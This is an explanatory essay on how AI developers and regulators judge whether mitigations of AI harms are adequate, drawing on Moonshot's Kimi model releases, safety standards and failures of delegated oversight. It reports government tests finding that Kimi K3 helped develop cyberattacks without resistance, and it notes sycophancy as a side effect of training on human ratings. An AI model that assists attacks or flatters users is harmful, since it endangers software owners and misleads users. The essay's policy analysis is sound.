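# How Developers Judge Whether Their Own Mitigations of AI Harms Are Adequate

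## What does it mean for a mitigation to be adequate?

Laws, technical standards and company policies now require many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the harms their systems may cause. A mitigation is any measure meant to make such a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from answering certain questions, a limit on who may use a system, or a person who reviews its decisions. Mitigations seldom remove a risk completely, so someone has to decide when the reduction is enough. Most existing rules leave much of that decision to the developer.

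In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI faced such a decision over Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model that it planned to release with open weights, so that anyone could download, run and modify it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the version for release solved 81%. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and gave the model the source code, a short hint and three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack.

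### Effectiveness and adequacy

The two scores measure the mitigation's effectiveness, or how much it reduces the risk, which is a question of fact. Maier is right that published comparisons with and without a mitigation are rare. The filter lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, doubling the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%.

A mitigation is adequate only if the remaining risk is low enough to release the model, which can't be judged from the scores alone. The filtered version scored 81%, more than twice the 33.3% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in the summer. But a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count, so by that comparison the filtered version adds little to what attackers can already download. Which comparison should govern the release depends on what one thinks Moonshot owes to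 the people whose software might be attacked.

Even the factual half is less certain than the decimals make it look. A real attacker can make more than three attempts, and nobody knows how many break-ins 9.5 points correspond to.

Residual risk is the risk left after mitigations are in place, and an acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding whether that risk is acceptable. The rule can be a number or, as in Moonshot's case, a sentence. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot said K3.1 Pro met this test because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check a comparison that rests on an internal benchmark.

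This criterion sets no upper limit. It allowed 81% in October, and it would allow 95% a year later if the closed models had advanced even further. It also applies the same scale to open and closed models, although their developers have different means of control. The owner of a closed model can watch how people use it and cut them off, while the developer of an open one, as Baptista notes, has much less ability to do either once the files have spread. Moonshot counters that open weights also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Trusting or distrusting Moonshot's measurements doesn't settle whether the release was a mistake.

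### Tolerable to whom?

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a short manual for people who write safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe product can therefore still carry some risk, and whether a product is safe depends on which risks are tolerable. The guide defines a tolerable risk as one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

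The phrase about society predates most of the AI industry. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, takes almost the same wording from the guide's 1999 edition. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide's current edition in July 2025.

The guide doesn't name anyone who speaks for society. It says a tolerable level of risk can be based on society's current values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost effectiveness. It also leaves open whether the manufacturer or the committee that writes a standard assesses the risk. A manufacturer may therefore end up estimating how much risk society will tolerate from its own product, and it may legitimately consider the cost of improving the product. This probably does little harm for protective helmets, because a long record of accidents leaves less room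 for disagreement, but the developer of a new kind of AI system has no such record.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, contrasts Guide 51, which defines safety by what society tolerates, with the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks whose thresholds the companies set themselves. The comparison of definitions is fair, but the gap is smaller in practice than Singhal suggests, because the manufacturer applying Guide 51 may also be the one estimating society's values. Still, under Guide 51 a critic can argue that the manufacturer got those values wrong, an objection that doesn't apply to a company that has promised only to respect its own thresholds.

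*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside rating of developers' safety policies, gave one developer 0% for consultation. The raters found no evidence that the company had asked the public or a regulator which levels of risk they consider acceptable.

The question matters because the people who accept a residual risk are often not the ones who bear it. In its voluntary AI risk framework, discussed in *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stresses that residual risks affect end users and communities as well as the organisation that deploys a system, but it leaves the tolerable level of risk to organisations, communities, regulators and sector norms. The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect by requiring providers of high-risk systems (those who develop a system and place it on the market) to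 bring residual risk to an acceptable level, though a European risk standard that would give the details is still in draft. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) reads the original proposal as assuming that some risk would remain even after a provider had met all the Act's specific requirements. On that reading, the duty to reach an acceptable level is a backup for risks the specific requirements miss.

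### Five choices inside one judgement

"Is this mitigation adequate?" looks like one question. Anyone who answers it has also answered these:

1. Which harms count?
2. How does one measure them?
3. How much remaining risk is acceptable?
4. Who takes the decision?
5. What does the developer disclose?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the developer's first three choices in the planning stage, before anyone has analysed a particular risk. It uses "mitigation" only for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. This excludes accepting a risk or passing it to someone else, for example by buying insurance.

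A team's list of harms depends partly on what it already knows how to fix. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of agentic products, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The developers tended to worry less about a risk when they trusted an existing safeguard or when the remedy looked easy. One prioritized leaks of proprietary data because nobody yet fully understood how to prevent them. Setting priorities this way is a sensible use of scarce engineering time, but a poor way to find out which harms matter most to people outside the company. It also leaves people unprotected if the team never gets round to applying the easy remedies.

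Measurement leaves just as much room for judgment, because whoever picks the measure can strongly influence whether a system meets a threshold, even one set by someone else. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026 using a different measure from Moonshot's. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they used a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, which measures how far a model advances through the stages of an attack. Moonshot's test counts only completed attacks. A model that gets most of the way every time without completing the attack would look harmless on Moonshot's test and worrying on the Carnegie Mellon benchmark.

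The acceptable level has to cover a mitigation's side effects as well, and a developer who reports only the harm that went down leaves out part of the residual risk. For example, developers commonly train models on human ratings of the models' answers. This makes the models less likely to comply with harmful requests but may also make them sycophantic, or too ready to tell users what they want to hear. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers could argue for the safety of their systems, treats this extra sycophancy as a risk that someone may knowingly accept. Guide 51 similarly cautions against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one.

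In safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it, and the developer documents the steps that led to the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds the same role implicit in much of what AI developers do when they release a model with its safety documentation. Leaving the role implicit is a problem because an outsider may be unable to tell who accepted which risk, or on what grounds.

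Others can review a developer's judgement only if the developer discloses the basis for it. Moonshot did comparatively well by publishing the score with and without the filter, as well as the principle behind the release. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. If Moonshot had published only the 81%, readers could not have known whether the filter had any effect.

### Functional risks and societal harms

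These choices are harder for some harms than for others. A functional risk is the risk that a system will fail, or do something a user prompts it to do, in a way specific enough to define and test. For example, a chatbot might give instructions for building a weapon. Testers can write several hundred requests, ask specialists to mark whether each answer is usable, and count the usable ones. They may disagree about borderline answers and about how many failures are too many, but they broadly agree on what a failure looks like.

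People can agree on what counts as a failure without knowing how large the risk is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, reports that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These developers had to choose a level of protection without knowing how large the danger was.

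People disagree about how to define and measure ethical and societal harms, which are harms to rights, fairness, social relations or institutions. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of the men who apply for a job and 20% of the women. One person considers the gap itself unfair. Another first wants to know whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of being recommended, which raises the questions of what "qualified" means and whose past decisions produced the record of who was qualified. A larger test set would make the figures more precise, but it wouldn't settle what counts as fair or how to measure it.

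The engineering vocabulary fits this second kind of harm badly. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a woman whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects has not obviously suffered any of these. Ziosi and colleagues include the inequality that biased outputs can worsen among the risks of advanced AI, yet they use Guide 51 as their main source of content because it suits settings where protecting life and physical integrity comes first. A developer who applies the guide's method to a hiring tool must first broaden its definition of harm.

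Many harms involve both a technical problem and a disagreement about values. The hiring tool might misread foreign diplomas, and an engineer could count and fix those errors without settling the dispute about fair selection. Similarly, a filter against weapons questions may also block questions from chemistry students. Testing can measure how often this happens, but it cannot settle whether those students should be refused for the sake of everyone else's safety.

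### Self-assessment, audit and approval

In a self-assessment, the developer runs the tests, applies the criterion and declares the result, as Moonshot did. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. The organisation may carry out this review itself, so an audit is not necessarily independent. If the only standard is the developer's own policy, even an outside auditor can confirm that the company followed it but has little basis for objecting that the policy is lax.

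When a product needs a regulator's approval, as new medicines do, it stays off the market until a public authority agrees. Testing by a government body is a weaker check. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the findings of one such test, by the British and American institutes. According to The Decoder, the model's safeguards did not block attempts to develop attacks, and the model helped without resistance. The testers had no stake in the product, but the decision about the weights stayed with Moonshot. Even a regulator that can refuse approval will often rely on tests that the applicant designed and ran, on harms that the applicant thought to list.

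## Why would a regulator leave the judgement to the developer?

Regulators rely on applicants mostly because applicants know more. An inspector may see a fish-processing plant once a year, while the people who run it know which machine jams and how the night shift deals with it. Most of the theory about when to use such knowledge, and how to avoid being misled by the people who have it, comes from regulating food, chemicals and mining.

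### Prescribe, measure or require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a certain kind of refrigeration for every meat plant. It can prescribe an outcome, such as a maximum level of bacteria in the finished meat, and let the plant decide how to get there. Or it can use what they call management-based regulation, which requires the firm to plan by identifying its hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and keeping records.

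Requiring firms to use a particular technology works when they are similar and their methods change slowly, because one rule then fits nearly all of them. Requiring a particular outcome works when the government can measure it cheaply. The case for requiring firms to make their own plans is strongest when neither condition holds.

Food safety is the main example. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect microbes, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant works out where contamination could occur, sets its own limit at each point where it can control the hazard, and records whether it stays within that limit.

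Firms won't necessarily plan well just because they know more, so Coglianese and Lazer model their incentives. Suppose planning costs a firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff M. The firm learns M only after planning. Without regulation, it plans if the expected value of M is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is positive. The regulator can add separate penalties for failing to plan and for failing to carry out the plan.

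Sometimes a penalty for inadequate planning is enough. A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer think it is more common for firms to neither plan enough nor act enough on their own. The regulator then needs to penalize both inadequate planning and failure to carry out the plan, and must be able to judge both.

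If a regulator penalises only a failure to act, firms may avoid looking for hazards. In one example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. An AI developer deciding whether to test for a bias that would be expensive to remove faces the same calculation.

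### Rules that the company writes and the state enforces

The criminologist John Braithwaite had proposed a stricter arrangement two decades earlier, in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Under his scheme, each company writes rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups can comment on the rules before a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. An internal compliance group then enforces them. If management overrules the group, the group's director must tell the agency or face criminal liability, and breaking the approved rules is itself an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which argues that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate to harsher measures when a firm does not cooperate.

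Braithwaite bases his case for internal inspectors partly on his interviews in the drug industry. At one Australian subsidiary of an American company, the government sent a single inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. Headquarters sent three inspectors for more than a week, twice a year, unannounced. They could also ask questions that employees had been told not to answer if a government official asked.

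He found no complete example of his scheme, though parts of it already existed. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the federal mine safety agency had to approve them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days for not following the company's approved plan. Under a voluntary AI safety framework, the company also writes its own rules, but without an agency's approval or the threat of prison.

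Secrecy is a difficulty for any such scheme because internal inspectors may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted this argument from drug companies in 1978 and agreed not to request the findings of their internal quality units in routine inspections. Braithwaite would let a company keep such reports confidential only as long as management followed the advice in them. That seems better than either full disclosure or none, although it depends on the compliance director being willing to report managers who ignore the advice.

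Braithwaite concedes that nothing can fully guarantee that independence, and that company lawyers would slip provisions past the agency. He also thinks some limits should never be negotiated with individual firms. For example, he thinks the maximum level of coal dust should be set nationally, and a mine that can't comply should close.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI is hard to regulate by prescription because it has many uses, it changes rapidly, and developers know more about it than regulators do (Coglianese and Crum, 2025, *Leashes, not guardrails*). A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, if a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may keep developers from checking whether it does. Regulating outcomes is often no easier, because the harmful outputs of a general-purpose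 model can be too numerous to list or too hard for an outsider to monitor.

They do not apply this argument to every system. An AI-assisted car brake can undergo the same test as any other brake, and a regulator could require chatbots to give a crisis line number to users who ask how to harm themselves. The argument for leaving judgement to the developer is therefore weaker for a functional risk that someone outside the company can define and test.

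The alternatives work badly under these conditions, but delegation may not work well either. Coglianese and Lazer themselves warn that whatever makes it hard to prescribe a technology or measure an outcome may also make it hard to recognise good management. An agency that can't tell which safeguards a model needs may also be unable to tell whether the developer's plan for choosing them is good.

Coglianese and Lazer also assume that the government broadly knows what it wants, even if it can't measure it well, and they ask who should choose the means. That assumption is reasonable for food poisoning, which everyone wants less of. It is much less reasonable for the hiring tool that recommends more men than women, because people disagree about what a fair result would be. A law that requires the developer to manage the risk of unfairness lets it choose part of the goal as well as the means,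 but knowing more about its own software doesn't qualify it to choose the goal.

### Compliance on paper

The obvious objection is that the developer has a conflict of interest. It pays for every additional safeguard and loses sales with every delay, while other people bear much of the remaining risk. It can get the answer it prefers without lying, by leaving out a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, and its expertise helps it guess which hazards those are.

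The early record of HACCP shows how inadequate a plan can be. Coglianese and Lazer report that when the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and the hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 of those 44. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they lacked the training to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether the plant was following it. The FDA visited fish processors once a year, and during about half of its inspections the relevant product line was not running, so the inspectors reviewed paperwork.

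Yet *Salmonella* in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after HACCP came in. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to the planning. But the USDA could check the plans against results, because it took its own samples and set limits for *Salmonella* alongside the planning rules. A plant with good records could still be caught if its meat was contaminated.

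Without such a measure, officials may come to treat the paperwork as the result. *Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how this happened with American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave little detail about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating what Edelman calls symbolic structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, only some of which changed how they treated people. Judges then increasingly accepted the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked.

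Symbolic compliance doesn't require bad faith, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe in the company's grievance procedure. More seriously, the regulated organisations end up defining what the law means, because courts base their idea of compliance on common industry practice. A vague duty to mitigate AI harms invites the same result. If most developers publish an impact assessment, a court or regulator may take publication as proof of care, whatever the assessment contains.

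Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* makes a broader objection that would hold even if every company were diligent. Lawmakers who treat AI harms as risks to manage usually assume that someone will use the technology, so they leave the developer to fix the system without considering whether anyone should use it for that purpose. Risk regulation also works best on harms that people can count. It tends to ignore other harms, such as a loss of dignity, or to present a choice of values as a technical finding. For example, a threshold for "fairness" may look like an engineering parameter, although someone had to decide which kind of unfairness to tolerate.

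Kaminski also asks what happens to people whom the safeguards fail. Risk regulation seldom compensates them, but a lawsuit can. A lawsuit can also reveal hazards that the company missed or preferred not to record, because the injured person has a reason to look for them. No one with that motive contributes to a developer's own risk file.

Her first point applies less to laws that ban some practices outright, as the EU's AI Act does for a few, but it still holds for everything those laws permit. It is also why better auditing alone would not be enough, since even an auditor who checks a fairness threshold perfectly has accepted somebody's choice of threshold.

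### Medical devices

Medical device makers have set their own criteria for acceptable risk for many years. They follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that uses the same basic idea of risk as Guide 51 and whose current edition dates from 2019. The manufacturer lists hazards, estimates their risks, adds controls and evaluates the risk that remains, first for each risk individually and then for the device as a whole.

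ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, since a single number would make little sense for both a thermometer and a heart valve. Top management must define a policy for setting these criteria that takes account of applicable regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. If a residual risk fails the criteria and further controls are impracticable, the manufacturer may still accept the risk by showing that the medical benefit outweighs it.

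The law limits the freedom this gives a device maker, which on paper is about as much as an AI developer has. EU law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, regardless of their own policy. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, called a notified body, must review the manufacturer's work before the device goes on sale. In the United States, the FDA itself decides whether to approve the highest-risk devices, normally based on clinical evidence.

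Checks continue after a device is sold. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the authorities, which can order the device off the market. Doctors, who don't work for the manufacturer, notice when implants fail. Injured patients can often sue, though this is harder in the United States for the riskiest devices because, as Kaminski notes, the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal device regulation can block claims under state law.

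Outside review is not enough if the reviewer looks only at documents. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. The certifier inspected the company's quality system on announced visits, and the company hid the unapproved gel. French authorities inspected the factory in 2010, partly because surgeons had reported ruptured implants, and found the fraud. The EU's later medical device regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples.

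### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation goes further than medical devices by letting employees of the manufacturer act for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated certification work for decades, and flying became very safe during that time. Delegation alone therefore can't explain the two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor's reading, and during development let it move the tail much further than originally planned. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds.

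The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this information.

Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

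The FAA's specialists were badly placed to object. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the certification documents did not present MCAS as a complete system, that information about it was scattered, and that the FAA knew too little about how it worked. Boeing had an interest in playing down how new MCAS was, because a bigger change could have meant expensive simulator training for pilots. The FAA kept the legal power to refuse approval, but it depended on Boeing for the information it needed to decide when to refuse.

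The FAA tolerated the residual risk for a time even after estimating it. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed within months. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and penalises managers who interfere with them.

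### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some AI developers and researchers now want to write safety cases for AI models. The British military had a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, when Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a hot air duct, a danger created by design features that had been in the aircraft for decades.

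The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry for the British government. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had prepared the safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005 to find this kind of hazard. Haddon-Cave concluded that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and that a careful version could have prevented the accident.

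He traced the failure largely to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety analysis as a documentation exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team did not check the work properly. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

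None of the three parties, the designer, the customer and the independent adviser, had the job of trying to prove the aircraft unsafe, though the arrangement looked sound on an organisation chart. Haddon-Cave recommended calling the document a "risk case" to focus attention on what might go wrong. He also recommended an independent airworthiness regulator, which the ministry created in 2010. The new name alone would probably have changed little, since a team convinced that its aircraft is safe can write a complacent risk case too.

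### What the outsiders could see

Every one of these industries had some kind of outside check, including the ones that failed, but in the failures no outsider looked past the company's own account in time. Poly Implant Prothèse's certifier did not find the gel. The FAA had the power to ground Boeing's aircraft but did not understand MCAS. The Nimrod team's independent adviser did not read the reports.

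Delegation has worked better where outsiders had another source of information and could act on it. The USDA could test the meat, surgeons could see ruptured implants, and miners could complain about the roof. Mine safety officials told Braithwaite that such complaints had led the agency to withdraw its approval of some roof plans. In each case, someone outside management had also set a minimum that the company could not lower by writing a more lenient plan. This comparison is informal, because inquiries investigate disasters and successful delegation rarely gets a long report.

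AI developers can point to similar sources of information for some functional risks. An outside tester can try to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot, much as a food inspector takes a sample. Many societal harms are harder to detect than a ruptured implant, which a surgeon can see and report. A woman whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually learns only that she didn't get the job.

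## How is guidance on mitigations written, and by whom?

A developer deciding whether that hiring tool is fair enough to sell can consult several voluntary documents. NIST, the American standards institute, wrote two of the best known, and ISO and the IEC, which also published Guide 51, produced three more. The documents contain much advice on finding risks, testing safeguards and keeping records, but none gives a figure for how much unfairness, or any other risk, may remain.

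### Two documents from NIST

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. While mapping, the organisation writes down its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is willing to accept to meet its objectives. While measuring, it chooses metrics for the most significant risks, checks regularly whether its existing controls work, and notes which risks it cannot or will not measure. Managing includes deciding whether to go ahead with the system and documenting the residual risks for buyers and users.

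Developers who follow these steps will learn something about effectiveness. The framework treats adequacy differently for safety and fairness. For safety, the organisation should demonstrate that the residual risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, which is at least a test, though the organisation chose the limit. The matching item on fairness covers only evaluating bias and documenting the results. The developer of the hiring tool could fully satisfy that item by measuring the gap between men and women and recording it as ten percentage points. Whether to do anything about the gap then depends on the developer's own priorities and resources.

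NIST states that its framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, and concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be much use where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. It comes closest to setting a limit when it advises stopping development and deployment if the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already happening. A tool that turns away somewhat too many women would probably not meet that threshold.

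Even the list of harms can change with the government. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is now revising the framework. A developer who takes its list of harms from the new version may have less reason to look for harms in these societal areas.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers a narrower problem, the misuse of large general-purpose models that others build products on. These foundation models are called dual-use if they could also help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. NIST recommends that developers decide in advance what level of misuse risk they would find unacceptable, have testers play attackers who try to get around the safeguards, and release the model only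 once they have the risk under control.

The draft also emphasises marginal risk, or how much a model adds to what malicious people can already do with existing technology. Marginal risk is sensible to measure, but a limit based on it loosens as other models improve, which is also the flaw in Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Misuse is a functional risk, so a threshold for it would be easier to write than one for fairness, but NIST still lets developers set the level. The Center for AI Policy praised the guidance in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) but requested five changes, starting with risk thresholds.

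AI 800-1 has not moved past this second draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* set a comment deadline of 15 March 2025. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, still lists NIST as processing the comments. The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that wrote the draft, is now CAISI, one of the two bodies that tested Kimi K3. The guidance is voluntary and has been provisional for nearly two years.

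### Three standards from ISO and the IEC

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements. The company must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, choose treatments, verify that they work, and revise any that don't. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

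This at least makes the risk owner explicit, because the company has to say who accepted which risks. But managers can still accept too much risk. Two companies selling the same hiring tool could set quite different criteria for unfairness and both get the certificate.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts a general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. It offers only guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. An organisation following it treats a risk, assesses how effective the treatment was, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it again if not. This separates effectiveness from adequacy more clearly than most company policies do. But the organisation also decides how much risk it may take, relative to its own objectives.

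ISO/IEC 42005 is the most relevant of the three to societal harms. It is a 2025 guide to assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. A developer using it would describe the system's intended and foreseeable uses, identify the people affected, and record likely benefits and harms. The developer would also set the thresholds for deciding which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review or restriction, and the procedure for approving the assessment.

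ISO 31000 and the standards that build on it define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's own objectives. That effect can be good or bad, and missing a sales target counts as a risk. Guide 51 and the EU's AI Act instead define risk by the probability and severity of harm.

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system because of this difference. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts treat risk and in the purpose of their management systems. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards, have still considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. But it is not meant to give its users a presumption of compliance with the Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).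 A provider certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may have done useful work, but will need other evidence to show a regulator that it complies with the Act.

All five documents are clear about what developers should do but vague about how good their safeguards must be. Developers should identify, measure, document and review, and their safeguards should be "appropriate" or in proportion to the risk. An auditor can easily check whether a record exists. To check whether a safeguard is appropriate, the auditor must first know how much risk is tolerable, which is what the developer hoped to learn from the guidance.

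### Why committees agree on steps

The guidance leaves out numerical limits for defensible reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to banks, hospitals and companies that make spam filters, and one limit would be unlikely to suit them all. NIST is not a regulator and couldn't enforce a limit if it set one.

The process ISO and the IEC use to write standards has a similar effect. National standards bodies send experts to a committee, which works by consensus. This means that no important group of interests keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, even if agreement isn't unanimous. A group that finds a sentence intolerable can therefore often get it changed.

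Suppose such a committee considered a rule that a hiring tool's recommendation rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. Companies with a larger gap would object. Equality organisations might object too, because the rule would appear to approve a gap of four points. A statistician would point out that a five-point gap could be due to chance among 50 applicants but hardly among 50,000. All of them could probably accept a sentence requiring the developer to choose an appropriate fairness measure and document the reasons. That sentence is more likely to reach the final text because it doesn't settle anything they disagree about.

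A French doctoral thesis on the European committee for AI standards supports this explanation. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) draws on interviews with committee members and an analysis of 436 AI ethics charters. The AI Act was supposed to turn some of the charters' general principles, such as fairness, into law, and technical standards were supposed to turn that law into requirements engineers could carry out. Gornet concludes that standards bodies have avoided hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, so the standards end up repeating the charters.

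In early 2025, Gornet was particularly worried about the draft "AI trustworthiness framework", which looked likely to repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. The committee has since divided the draft into two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. This division does not necessarily make the new versions more precise.

She proposes writing standards for particular uses. Such standards would help with measurement, since one for hiring tools could specify which groups to compare and how many applicants a test needs. They would help less with setting the acceptable level, because people who agree on how to measure a gap can still disagree about how large a gap to allow.

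### Inside JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee that Gornet studied, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The European Commission formally requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. If the Commission approves a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Despite this legal effect, the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman described standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based".

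Nobody outside the committee can say exactly who sits on it, because the online platform for its documents records which national standards body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics, and pointed to a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

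This is weaker evidence of balance than it sounds. According to ETUC's newsletter, 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, so more than half means at least 74. If everyone who didn't answer worked in industry, the non-industry share could be as low as 38%. The true share is probably higher, but "independents" might include consultants whose clients include technology companies.

A headcount also doesn't measure how much each person can do. Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money. The workload is considerable. JTC 21 received 1,288 comments when it put prEN 18286, its draft standard on quality management, out for public enquiry. An editor proposed a response to each comment, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London for requests to reconsider those responses. Other groups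 were revising drafts on bias, data quality, accuracy and human oversight at the same time. A charity with one part-time expert has to choose which of these groups to join, while a large company can send a specialist to each.

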